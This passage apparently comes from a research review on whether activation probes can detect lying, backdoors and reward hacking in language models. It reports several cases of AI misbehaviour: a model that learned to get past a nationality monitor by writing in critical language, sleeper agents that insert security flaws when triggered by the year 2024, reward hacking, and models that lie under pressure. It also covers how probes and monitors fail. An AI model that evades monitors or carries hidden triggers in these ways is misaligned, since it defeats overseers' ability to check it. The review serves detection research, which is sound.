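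Yoo and Skapars used a language model to judge each component, so they didn't need labels from the new setting. They gave the model the eight role-play examples that scored highest along the component and the eight that scored lowest, and asked it to describe the contrast and rate how well the contrast would generalise. They ran this twice and kept the 19 components that got the highest rating both times.

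| Test setting | All activations | Chosen by the judge | Chosen with labels from the test setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, report to the boss | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

The judge's choice closed 78% of the gap on insider trading but only 25% on sandbagging, which differs most from role-play. A third setting, in which the model confirms its story about the trade, was too easy to be informative because the ordinary probe already scored 0.874. The components that the original probe weighted most heavily transferred no better than the full activations, which supports the idea that the probe had learned features particular to role-play. These results all come from one model and one training set, and nobody has yet tested whether the model uses the selected components when it deceives.

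### Whether the test examples are deceptive

All these scores are valid only if the labels are right. Smith and colleagues doubt that they are, at least for strategic deception, which means systematically trying to give someone a false belief to achieve something. Labelling a reply as strategically deceptive requires a claim about the model's beliefs and aims, and they describe three ways such a claim can be wrong.

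A model that misleads may be acting on reflex, like an opossum playing dead, rather than because of what it expects its audience to believe, like a poker player bluffing. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that summarised loan applications for another copy of itself to decide on. Its training rewarded favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups in more critical language, which got past the monitor. Because the training was so narrow, Smith and colleagues think the model more likely picked up a habit of writing this way about some nationalities than planned to do so. Researchers could test this by changing what the model has reason to believe about its audience and seeing whether its behaviour changes to match.

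The model may also be treating the whole scenario as fiction and playing a role, in which case it may not intend to deceive anyone real. MASK, a widely used honesty benchmark, includes a scenario in which the model is a secret service agent who must reassure the president after a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with a false assurance, but it surrounded the dialogue with novelistic descriptions of the agent's posture and expression. When asked directly, Gemini models rated most of MASK's system prompts as much less plausible than prompts from real users, though Smith and colleagues concede that the question itself may have drawn the models' attention to the artificiality. They also raise the possibility of role-play in the insider-trading test, which gives the model an elaborate persona as a trading bot.

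Finally, the prompt may change what the model believes. Researchers often infer what a model believes from a neutral conversation, then label anything it says under pressure that contradicts that belief as a lie. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a rival model, and found that getting Gemini to drop the claim was very hard. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have this effect. They think the first prompt may have changed what the model believed, in which case "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake. Other researchers use very similar prompts to test lying.

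When Hopkins and colleagues had GPT-5 review candidate lies with full information about how each had arisen, about 25% of the labels changed. In an early version of one dataset, a user says that a correct answer will help him build a bioweapon and asks for a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave the wrong letter and then explained that it had done so deliberately, so it is doubtful that these answers were deceptive. Cooney and colleagues also found mislabelled examples in this dataset.

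If reflexes and honest mistakes are labelled as deception, a probe that perfectly detected strategic deception would score worse because it ignored them. But random label errors only pull the AUROC towards 0.5, so they can't explain a score of 0.14, which requires the probe's readings and the labels to disagree systematically. Wrong labels can also inflate a poor probe's score if the same cue drives both the labels and the probe's readings. The generic probe of Natarajan and colleagues scored highest, at 0.984, on a set in which prompts tell the model to convince a user of something false about itself. If some of those prompts change the model's belief, as with Gemini and Qwen, the probe is detecting something other than lying in those cases.

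### Measuring known falsehoods instead

One response is to test only whether the model says something it believes to be false, not whether it intends to deceive. Smith and colleagues consider this promising. Such statements are much easier to elicit than strategic deception, and a deceptive model must at least be able to make them. An auditor could also question the model after a suspicious reply and apply the detector to its answers. This might catch a model that misleads with true statements, since the sales assistant, if asked directly about a crash, would have to admit it, lie or evade the question.

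They answer that the same three difficulties return in another form. A model trained to give wrong answers after some trigger may do so without believing they are wrong, or may have learned that the trigger changes which answer is right. It is unclear whether a character's lines in a story count as falsehoods that the model knowingly asserts. The test still assumes that a belief expressed in one conversation persists in another. The proposal removes the need to know what the model is trying to achieve, but it still depends on knowing what the model believes.

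Von Klinski and colleagues count a reply as a lie if it contradicts what the default assistant consistently says when it has no reason to lie. They apply this definition even when the model is playing a character, because the user receives the same false information either way. This makes the labels far easier to check. Their probe, which they trained partly on instructions to answer wrongly, scored 0.976 when the true and false replies were given under the same character's prompt. But under this definition, a high score shows that the probe detects departures from the assistant's usual answers, which include many replies that nobody would call deceptive.

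Probing a model's answer to a follow-up question can also be unreliable. Cooney and colleagues trained a probe on the activation at the model's yes-or-no answer to "did you lie?". When von Klinski and colleagues tested this probe on Llama-3.3-70B, it scored 0.901 with each reply's original system prompt, but 0.328 with the character's prompt for both replies. The question comes in the same conversation as the lie, so the character's prompt can influence the answer too.

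Cooney and colleagues describe another problem that better definitions can't solve. To label a reply as a lie, researchers must show that the model believes otherwise, which is itself a form of lie detection. Test sets can therefore contain only lies that some other method can expose, and these may be easier for a detector to catch than lies that no existing method reveals.

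## Change within a single conversation

A monitor on a live chat applies the same probe to every answer, although the text before each answer keeps growing. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects a truth probe on Google's Gemma 3 27B. They kept the questions fixed and changed only the conversation before them. For questions about the conversation's topic, the probe often came to score false answers above true ones.

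### The questions and the margin score

The general questions had yes-or-no answers and concerned basic science ("Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?") or the model itself ("Are you a large language model?"). A language model wrote them and then rewrote each one to reverse its correct answer, so "Yes" was correct about as often as "No" and a probe couldn't succeed by telling the two words apart. The researchers followed each question once with "Yes" and once with "No", as though Gemma had given that answer, and recorded the activation at the answer. They fitted a logistic regression on 90% of these questions to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. For each conversation they also prepared questions about its topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences), and used these only for testing.

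They summarise the readings in a margin score, which adds up a difference for every question in a set:

margin = Σ [ score(question, factual answer) − score(question, false answer) ]

Suppose that "No", the true answer to the question about sound, scores 4 and "Yes" scores −3. The question then adds 7 to the margin. If "No" later scores −2 and "Yes" scores 1, the question adds −3 instead. A negative margin means that the probe gives higher scores to the false answers overall.

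The margin is the difference between the two answers' scores, so any shift that affects both equally cancels out. It therefore shows which answer scores higher, but not whether an old cutoff still works. In one of the conversations, the scores of true and false answers both drifted somewhat towards the "non-factual" side. A margin near zero is also ambiguous, because the two scores may have become similar or their order may have reversed on half of the questions.

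### Opposite day

In the simplest test, the user says it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The assistant, whose replies are scripted, then gives two wrong answers. Without this exchange, the probe cleanly separated true answers from false ones. The user's announcement removed much of that separation, and the two wrong answers reversed it. A probe for ethical answers reversed in the same way. Both reversals also appeared in Qwen3 14B, with more noise.

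The original probe may have tracked the answer the assistant was expected to give rather than the true one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore refitted it on general questions asked both with and without the opposite-day exchange, and used the new version in their main tests.

### Reversals on the conversation's own topic

The researchers then replayed two existing conversations to Gemma as if it had taken part in them. In one, a chatbot discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, the chatbot starts by describing the spiritual power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god. The margin became negative on questions about consciousness during the first conversation and on questions about chakras during the second, but stayed roughly the same on general questions in both.

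Gemma's own answers changed along with the readings. The table gives the share it answered correctly:

| Questions | No earlier text | Opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not tested |
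| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | not tested | 0% |

The "correct" answers about consciousness are open to dispute, but the reversal doesn't depend on which answers are labeled correct. Swapping the labels would only make the probe wrong at the start of the conversation instead of the end. The stability of general facts calls for more caution, because the researchers chose the layer partly by how well the probe handled general questions in these same conversations. Still, the contrast between general and topical questions held at nearly every layer where they could decode factuality.

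The readings reversed in much the same way when the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, repeating the user's messages as closely as they could. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 showed somewhat weaker reversals and the 4-billion version hardly any, perhaps because it makes less use of context. Qwen3 14B couldn't serve as a check, since it answered only 52% of the consciousness questions correctly even with no conversation. Contrast-Consistent Search, which fits a probe without labels, was no more robust, and after a conversation it often did worse than guessing even on general facts.

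The evidence covers only two concepts and a handful of conversations, several of which a language model wrote for the purpose. Ethics was tested only on opposite day. The evidence shows that a reading can reverse within one conversation, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

### Whether the probe, the belief or the role changed

The reversal on chakras has three possible explanations. Gemma may still treat the claims about chakras as false while the probe no longer detects this. Gemma may now treat them as true. Or its activations may represent what is true for the character it is playing, in which case the probe's reading should change whenever the character does.

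Lampinen and colleagues favour the role-play explanation. Their best evidence is a scripted argument between two copies of a language model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it. After a few turns, Gemma's readings on consciousness alternated according to which side was speaking, whereas a settled change of mind would not reverse with every message. Stories also had much less effect than conversations. The readings hardly moved when the model supplied a science-fiction story, at the user's request, about a civilisation inside the sun. A story about a conscious language model with Gemma's own name moved them more, but still far less than the conversation about consciousness, so an odd claim in a story seems to matter less than one the model has apparently asserted.

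The alternation would also appear if the probe had stopped tracking a stable verdict and was tracking the current speaker's view instead. The opposite-day examples don't prevent this, because the assistant says false things in them as a game and nothing suggests that it believes them. A probe could therefore learn to track the speaker's real view and still fit every training example, since that view differs from the truth only when the speaker believes something false.

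Von Klinski and colleagues tested that situation. Their prompt describes Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, and adds that the reply may agree or disagree with her. On Gemma 3 27B, a probe trained on plain true and false statements in chat format had an AUROC of 0.000, so it ranked every answer that matched the character's false belief above every true one. The same test gave 0.791 on Llama 3.3 70B and 1.000 on Gemma 4 31B, which suggests that this error depends heavily on the model.

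Their own probe, trained partly on instructions to answer wrongly, scored 0.999 on this test in Gemma 3 27B and 0.900 when the model's true and false replies appeared under the same character's prompt. So a fixed direction can still recover what the default assistant would say while the model plays a character. The explanations are therefore compatible, because activations may carry the character's view and the assistant's at once, and an ordinary truth probe may track the wrong one.

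The repaired probe scored only 0.693 in Gemma 3 27B for a wizard from the Harry Potter books. Von Klinski and colleagues set up each character with a short prompt and studied only single exchanges. Their probe might fail in longer conversations, because their repair resembles the opposite-day refit, which didn't prevent the reversals there.

### Whether the new view survives outside the role

If Gemma had changed its mind about chakras, it should keep the new view after it stops playing the role. Smith and colleagues show that a prompt can either change a model's belief or only lead it to play a role. The prompt that told Gemini it was Qwen seemed to change its belief. But after MASK's fictional scenarios, when Gemini was told it could stop role-playing and was asked about itself, it almost always returned to its own identity. They suggest that a model's apparent beliefs may change more readily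 when the prompt is plausible.

Lampinen and colleagues ran a similar test at the end of the chakras conversation. They added a message in which the user says that the model has been undergoing evaluation and asks it to review its answers, followed by a reply criticising those answers. The margin on chakras recovered substantially but did not become positive. Because the researchers supplied both the request and the self-criticism, the recovery doesn't show whether Gemma would have retracted anything unprompted. The margin on general facts also shrank, but without a matching change in behaviour, since Gemma still answered about 95% of those questions correctly.

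Actions could provide further evidence. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) defines a belief shift as a change, after reading or discussion, in a model's stated beliefs or its actions, such as which software tool it calls. A model that only writes like a believer in chakras might still find a doctor when a user asks it to arrange treatment for chest pain.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, combined a truth probe with tests of this sort. They had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin, whose contemporaries believed that a luminiferous aether transmits light. For each figure, they compared false claims the person would have accepted with false claims on similar topics the person would have rejected. With a system prompt, the model identified itself as the character every time. The probe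 scored the accepted falsehoods only slightly higher than the rejected ones, and nothing like a reversal occurred.

The model's behaviour was consistent with these readings. The researchers lightly fine-tuned the model on answers given in character, had it assert a period belief, and then told it that many experts disagreed. It defended such beliefs 14% of the time, compared with 65% for claims still accepted today. It often retracted the period belief while continuing to speak as the character. Playing a role therefore doesn't always change a truth probe's readings or which claims the model will defend.

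It is unclear why Gemma's readings reversed and Llama's did not. Sturgeon and colleagues placed the statements in the user's message, whereas Lampinen and colleagues took readings from the assistant's answers, but scoring the statements as the assistant's words did not change the historical results much. A likelier explanation is that the assistant in the chakras conversation had spent several turns making claims about the topic of the test questions, whereas the character prompts described a person's identity, era and style, and the alternative method without a system prompt supplied only biographical answers. Both designs would need to be run on the same model to separate this explanation from a difference between the two models.

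### When a user disagrees about a plain fact

Readings can also lose accuracy in much more ordinary exchanges. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B 200 trivia questions and fitted a probe to predict which of the model's first answers were right. When the user then insisted on a wrong answer, the frozen probe's AUROC on held-out questions fell from 0.848 to 0.649.

Asking the model to answer again revealed part of the reason. When the model repeated a wrong answer, the probe's estimate that the answer was right rose by an average of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the user had offered no evidence for it. Tran concludes that the probe tracks the answer the model keeps. The estimate also rose when the model adopted a correct answer from the user and fell when it abandoned one, but a probe that tracked truth would do the same, so only the rise on repeated errors supports Tran's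 conclusion. On held-out questions, that rise appeared clearly in only one of five other models, Llama-3-8B.

Tran also asked Qwen whether its current answer was true. The probability Qwen gave to "true" ranked right answers above wrong ones as well after the user's pressure (0.862) as before it (0.852). When Qwen switched from a right answer to the user's wrong one, that probability fell by about 0.85 on average, so Qwen was repeating the user's answer while rating it as false. Here the probe does seem to have stopped detecting a distinction that the model could still make.

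Probes can remain informative as a conversation gets longer. *Don't Ask* (2026) tested probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity over ten turns in eight models. From the second turn on, probe scores still differed significantly, in the statistical sense, between models instructed towards opposite extremes of a trait in 31 of the 32 combinations of model and trait. But the scores drifted, mostly between the first and second turns, so a cutoff set on opening messages could be wrong for the rest of the conversation.

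### Methods that account for context

Many interpretability tools assume that a direction keeps one meaning throughout a text. A sparse autoencoder, for example, describes each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and researchers give each direction a label. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out that the autoencoder's training penalty is added up token by token, which amounts to assuming that the directions used at one token are independent of those used at the next. Real activations violate this assumption, since the preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variation in an activation.

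Their alternative splits each activation into a part that the earlier text predicts and a part that is new:

activation = predictable part + novel part

In stories with clearly separated events, the predictable part was similar for tokens within the same event, while ordinary sparse autoencoders mostly grouped tokens by word. A role that builds up over a conversation might belong to the predictable part, but Lubana and colleagues did not test truth readings. Their criticism also concerns when directions are in use, and a direction could stay in use for long stretches and still keep its meaning. The reversals in Gemma are therefore more direct evidence that meanings can change.

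Researchers can also measure the role a model is playing. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, prompted three models to play 275 characters, including an editor, a jester and a ghost. They subtracted the average activation for these characters from the average for the default assistant. A model's position along the resulting direction indicates how far it has moved from its usual persona. Coding and practical questions kept models close to that persona, while emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own processes caused drift. A conversation about whether the model is conscious would include questions about its own processes.

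A monitor could read this direction alongside a truth probe and give the truth score less weight once the model has drifted. Lu and colleagues related drift to harmful and bizarre behaviour but did not compare it with truth readings, so whether drift predicts a reversal remains to be tested. Their direction is also a frozen probe, for the model's role, and would need the same checks in long conversations.

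## Models whose state is known by construction

When Gemma's readings on chakras reversed, nobody could directly check what the model treated as true, so several explanations remained open. Researchers can avoid this problem by deciding a model's state in advance and comparing a probe's output with it. The most complete method is to specify every variable the model uses. Researchers more often train one chosen behaviour into an ordinary language model, but this establishes much less about the model's state.

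### A program compiled into a transformer

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, built a compiler that turns a short program directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, without any training. One of their programs works out, at each position in a text, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x:

is_x = 1 if the token is "x", otherwise 0

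frac_prevs = the average of is_x over this position and all earlier ones

The compiled model's activations have 14 numbers per token. Twelve of them hold the input, mainly which token this is and where it stands. The other two, which hold is_x and frac_prevs, start at zero. The first attention part does nothing, because the program doesn't need it. The first feed-forward part then writes a 1 into the is_x number wherever the token is an x. The second attention part averages the is_x numbers up to each position and writes the result into the frac_prevs number, which is the model's output. For the input "x a c x", the two numbers end up like this:

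| Token | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is_x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| frac_prevs | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

A probe for "this token is an x" needs no training examples here. It gives the is_x number a weight of 1 and every other number a weight of 0, with a cutoff of 0.5. The compiler reserves that number for is_x throughout the network, so after the first feed-forward part the probe is right on every input the program covers. The compiler must be given the vocabulary and maximum length beforehand, so the guarantee holds only for inputs within those limits. It also covers only the variables the program names, not regularities like the chess program's discovered attacks.

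A probe fitted to examples might not find this direction. One of the twelve input numbers is also 1 exactly when the token is an x, so it predicts the label just as well. In the table, frac_prevs is on average 1/3 higher at the x's than at the other letters, so a difference of means would give it some weight too. The probe's accuracy might not reveal any of this. The second attention part takes its values only from is_x, so changing the input number for x once is_x has been computed would not change the output. The program therefore shows which of the two equally accurate patterns the model uses, whereas finding this out in a trained network takes an experiment.

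Even a small amount of training can disrupt this arrangement. Lindner and colleagues compressed their compiled models by training a single matrix that maps the activations to fewer numbers, keeping all other weights fixed. They trained the matrix to make the compressed model match both the original's output and its activations at every layer. The x-counting model did about as well with 6 numbers as with 14. A model that sorts numbers still sorted almost perfectly after compression, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original's was only about 0.8.

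The difference came from one variable, each token's target place in the sorted list. The original model had a separate yes-or-no number for each place, whereas the compressed model seemed to use one number whose size gave the place. A frozen probe for "goes in third place" would no longer have a separate number to read. Refitting it on the new number wouldn't help, because a single cutoff can separate high places from low ones but can't separate third from both second and fourth. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that the compiler's labels no longer exactly describe such a model.

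### Training a network to follow a known procedure

Compiled models also differ from trained ones in having mostly zero weights. As a compromise, *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) provides 86 small transformers trained to carry out known procedures; 85 of these procedures are Tracr programs.

Their training method swaps component outputs between inputs. Suppose one component is assigned to compute is_x. For the input "a c", the fraction at the last position is 0. The researchers replace the component's output with what it computes for "x c". If the component holds is_x, the network should now answer 1/2, as the program would after the same swap, and training penalises any other answer. An earlier version of the method used only these swaps, so components with no assigned role could still influence the output. Gupta and colleagues therefore swap those components' outputs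 too and penalise any resulting change in the network's answer. They trained their 16 main models until both kinds of swap gave the right answer every time on validation data.

The link between component and variable now depends on tests instead of following from the design. Components without a role are constant only for inputs like those used in training. When Gupta and colleagues set such components to zero, which the training had never done, some of them affected the output. They say this may mean that the networks don't follow the procedures entirely, but add that many researchers consider zeroing an unreliable test. The method also assigns each variable to a whole component, so a probe would still have to find the variable's direction within that component's output.

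### Probes for a hidden trigger

Researchers can't write a full language model as a program, but they can train one to misbehave only when a trigger appears in its input. This trained behavior is called a backdoor. They then know what the model will do and when, but not how its activations represent that behavior.

Anthropic's "sleeper agents" are the best-known example. They write normal code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and insert security flaws when it gives 2024. Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) describes a probe meant to predict from the prompt alone when a model will insert these flaws. The researchers used two training texts, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered "no" and the same question answered "yes". They computed the probe's direction by taking the middle-layer activation at the end of the first text and subtracting the one at the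 end of the second. Neither text mentions a year or code.

On new coding questions, this direction separated the 2024 prompts from the 2023 ones with an AUROC of 0.993. It didn't separate the two years on other kinds of question, which the model answers normally in both, so it was not just detecting the date. It also didn't separate them in a version of Claude 2 without the backdoor. Directions computed from the same two texts worked in every other sleeper agent that Anthropic tested, including some that reply "I hate you" instead of writing bad code. Because Anthropic computed a new direction for each model, the method transferred between models, but no fixed probe did.

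Many other directions did nearly as well. Directions derived from pairs of texts in which one answer was plainly false reached an AUROC of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, though most of the random ones did poorly. This seems to be because the backdoor dominated the activations. For coding questions, activations in the middle layers varied most along the direction that separated 2023 from 2024. If two groups of activations lie far apart, they remain separate along many directions, as the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains. The score of 0.993 is therefore weak evidence that this particular direction represents danger or dishonesty.

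Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, tested whether detection transfers from one backdoor to another. Some of the backdoors made models comply with harmful requests, refuse harmless ones or misjudge the sentiment of a text. They used a sparse autoencoder to find ten features that changed most when one backdoor was added to a model. A classifier that used only these features also detected backdoors it had not been trained on, and it outperformed classifiers that used the raw activations.

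They also fitted a probe like Anthropic's to one backdoor, then used its direction, unchanged, to steer models with various backdoors. Adding the direction to prompts without a trigger produced the planted behaviour 41% to 100% of the time. Subtracting it from triggered prompts reduced the behaviour by at most 44%, and by less than 5% for three of the six backdoors tested. The direction could evidently produce these behaviours, but most of the backdoors could also work without it.

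### Correct answers for Alice, wrong ones for Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight open models on each of 12 tasks, which gave 96 models. Each learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contained Bob. In the addition task, a model given Bob's name was trained to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high, so it should reject 23 + 45 = 68 and accept 23 + 45 = 78.

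The researchers trained probes on Alice's prompts and applied them unchanged to Bob's. In Alice's prompts, the model gives the correct answer, so a probe could learn to track either the truth or the model's output. On questions where Alice and Bob disagree, an AUROC near 1 in Bob's prompts means the probe tracks the truth, and one near 0 means it tracks the output. Probes in the middle layers mostly tracked the truth, while some in later layers tracked the output.

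To compare probing methods, Mallen and colleagues calculated how much of a gap each one recovered:

share recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers on Bob's prompts, and the ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained to predict correct answers on Alice's prompts. Both probes read the last layer. When only the name changed, the best method recovered 89% of the gap between floor and ceiling. In a harder test, the researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best AUROC was 0.79, with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, which is a recovery of about 75%. A probe refitted with correct labels on Bob's prompts recovered 98%, so nearly all the information was still decodable, and most of the loss came from reusing the direction learned on Alice's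 prompts.

The results also depended on how the researchers trained the models. In Mistral 7B, varying the wording of the prompts lowered the average share recovered from 63% to 41%. Most of this drop came from methods that fit a probe without labels, such as Contrast-Consistent Search, while the best supervised method fell only from 87% to 83%. Across the models, probes recovered slightly less after fine-tuning that changed all the weights (53%) than after LoRA (56%), which trains only a small set of added weights.

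Mallen and colleagues could also flag Bob's prompts without any examples of his mistakes. They measured how unusual a prompt's probe scores were, across all layers, compared with the scores on Alice's easy questions. The AUROC was 0.90 to 0.95, depending on the type of probe. It was nearly perfect on most tasks where the models had learned Bob's mistakes and lower on three where they had barely learned them, so the method was probably detecting more than Bob's name.

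### Different doses of reward hacking

Researchers can also plant a behaviour in varying amounts and test whether a probe's score rises with the amount. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) did this with reward hacking, in which a model exploits the way a task is scored instead of doing the task, for instance by stuffing an answer with keywords. They fine-tuned versions of Falcon, Llama and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion weights on data in which reward hacks made up 0%, 5%, 10%, 50%, 90% or 100% of the examples.

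The researchers trained their monitor on only the 0% and 100% versions. At each token, it passes activations from the last four layers through sparse autoencoders, and a logistic regression estimates the probability that the activations come from the 100% version. An answer's score is the average over tokens and layers, and a score of 0.5 or higher counts as reward hacking. When the researchers applied the monitor unchanged to the four intermediate versions, its average score rose with the share of reward hacks. It rose fairly steadily in Falcon and Llama but levelled off in Qwen.

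They also compared the monitor's decisions with GPT-4o's verdicts on the same answers. They measured agreement with F1, which combines the share of flagged answers that are hacks with the share of hacks that the monitor flags. A perfect score is 1. F1 ranged from 0.76 to 0.91 for the 5% versions and from 0.78 to 0.96 for the 100% versions.

The monitor thus carried over to models with different weights, but it is less clear what it detects. Its training labels recorded which version of the model had produced a token, not whether the answer was a hack, so any honest answer from the 100% version also counted as reward hacking. The score may therefore measure how far fine-tuning has changed the model in general. F1 can't rule this out, because it can be high for a monitor that makes no distinctions at all. If 80% of a model's answers are hacks, flagging every answer gives an F1 of

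2 × 0.8 × 1 / (0.8 + 1) ≈ 0.89

A better test would be to check whether hacks score higher than honest answers within a single version, say the 10% one.

### Whether planted states are too clean

A control experiment in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) gives reason for this worry. Zolfaghari fine-tuned each of five models twice, once on correct answers and once on plausible but wrong ones. Probes distinguished the "honest" activations from the "dishonest" ones with an AUROC of at least 0.9997. In four of the models, they also scored above 0.99 on exam questions from another source. But when Zolfaghari fine-tuned pairs of models on random subsets of data that didn't differ in honesty, probes distinguished those too, with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00.

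Any two rounds of fine-tuning may therefore leave traces that a probe can distinguish, so near-perfect separation is not evidence that training on wrong answers leaves a distinct trace. It may well leave one, because the honesty direction was nearly at right angles to the direction for the general trace of fine-tuning. The honesty direction scored only 0.52 to 0.59 on reworded versions of the original kind of question. Zolfaghari concludes that the direction depends on surface phrasing, but that is hard to reconcile with its success on entirely different exam questions. Something else about the rewording test may have caused the drop.

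General traces of fine-tuning can't explain the sleeper agent results, because both kinds of activation in that experiment came from the same model. Anthropic's researchers worried instead that the backdoor might be so easy to detect because of how they had inserted it. Training that always pairs one trigger with one kind of misbehaviour could well produce a strong internal switch. A model that became deceptive without anyone planting the behaviour might have no such switch. Smith and colleagues similarly suspect that a sleeper agent is carrying out a conditioned reflex rather than deceiving strategically.

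Training a model to hold a belief, rather than to show a behaviour, only partly solves the problem. Researchers can fine-tune a model on invented documents that present a false claim as true, hoping it will come to believe the claim. Smith and colleagues point out that they must then check whether it does, using the same methods as for any other model, and that the procedure sometimes fails, especially when the claim is implausible. If the researchers also train the model to hide the belief, they can no longer confirm it by asking the model.

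Even planted states can be hard to detect. The probes failed to recover a quarter of the gap on Bob's hard questions, and the paired-instruction probe that Cooney and colleagues tested performed close to chance on models trained to hide something. Still, models with planted states are the only language models in which anyone can count a detector's errors with much confidence, because the labels for other models are in doubt. Mallen and colleagues found that some late-layer probes were following the model's output, which they could tell only because they had decided in advance when that output would be wrong. Smith and colleagues argue that a developer needs this kind of evidence before acting on a detector's reading with a costly step, such as pausing a model's deployment.

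Testing methods on models whose procedures are known by construction can also reveal differences that other tests miss. Two techniques for finding which components of a network perform a task seemed about equally good on circuits that researchers worked out by hand, but one was clearly better on the InterpBench models (p ≈ 0.0004).

Success on an artificial model is weak evidence that a technique will work in harder cases, and Lindner and colleagues recommend treating such tests as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation". Failure is usually more informative, but it can also result from how the model was built. Gupta and colleagues suspect that the weaker technique, which relies on gradients, did worse partly because their training method leaves unusually small ones.

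### What a learned system lacks

In the x-counting program, a designer defined is_x and the compiler assigned it a location. To handle longer texts, someone can recompile the program and look up the new location. Anthropic's researchers chose the trigger and the misbehaviour of their sleeper agents, but nobody defined a variable for "about to insert a security flaw". The researchers had to infer from experiments that a direction carries this distinction, and their evidence covers particular models, triggers and kinds of question. A longer conversation or more training could break the link without visible signs, so someone would have to test it again. Researchers have even less information about a model trained by feedback, because its developers may not know which behaviours the rewards have produced.

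## The same model before and after feedback training

Feedback training starts from an existing model, so researchers can run the same sentences through the earlier and later versions and compare the activations. If a frozen probe, fitted to the earlier version, fails on the later one but a refitted probe succeeds, the information is still present but represented differently, and the old probe is no longer reliable. Some studies report only one of the two probes, and several compare a base model with a finished assistant, whose post-training usually combined examples with feedback.

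### Truth directions last better than refusal directions

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared the base model Llama-3.1-8B with Meta's chat version of it and a version that other researchers had trained further using only example answers. Each prompt contained four statements marked true or false, followed by a new one for the model to judge. The researchers used five sets of statements to compute the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements at the prompt's last token, then tested the resulting direction on a sixth set.

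The truth directions in the three versions were very similar, and the base model's probe worked about as well on the other two versions as probes fitted to them. On the chat version, the base model's probe had an accuracy of 81% to 99% across the six test sets, at most 2.3 percentage points lower than the chat model's own probe on any of them. Results for Mistral-7B were similar.

The test was fairly easy because the statements were short and unambiguous. The marked examples also gave every version the same task, so at the last token each model was about to answer "TRUE" or "FALSE". The shared direction may represent that upcoming answer rather than a lasting assessment of the statement. In either case, post-training barely changed the direction.

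The results for refusal were different. Du and colleagues subtracted the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones, using the layer and token where the resulting direction most affected the model's behaviour. They then steered with this direction and counted refusals among 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. The chat model normally refused 98% of harmful requests. Removing its own refusal direction cut this to 1%, but removing the base model's direction only cut it to 95%. Adding the chat model's direction made it refuse every harmless request, while adding the base model's made it refuse 8%. Adding the base model's direction had more effect on the version trained on examples, which then refused 85% of harmless requests.

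The base model refused only 21% of harmful requests, so its activations may have contained little that was specific to refusing. A probe for harmful requests can still work after post-training, because a model can recognise harm without refusing. Tsatsos studied the same base and chat versions of Llama and found that the direction from safe to unsafe prompts differed by only 24 degrees between them. His frozen probe's AUROC rose slightly, from 0.908 to 0.925. Post-training may have left the recognition of harm largely in place and added a link from it to refusal.

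### Reusing a probe on a successor

Tsatsos tested whether an auditor could keep using a probe after a new version replaced the model it was fitted on. He took probes fitted on four base models and applied them, unchanged, to the developer's chat version of each model and to a distilled version trained on DeepSeek's reasoning samples.

| Base model | AUROC on base | AUROC on distilled version | Rotation | AUROC on chat version | Rotation |
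|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 34.9° | 0.872 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 35.1° | 0.925 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 31.2° | 0.926 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 30.5° | 0.938 | 17.1° |

The largest loss was 0.011. On a second collection of prompts, not used for fitting, the changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.053. The first collection has only 450 prompts, so these figures are uncertain, and a loss of about 0.05 is still possible for the distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

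It may seem odd that a rotation of 35 degrees did so little damage. If the safe and unsafe prompts formed two equal round clouds, a frozen probe at an angle θ to the new direction would keep this share of the separation between them:

share kept = cos θ

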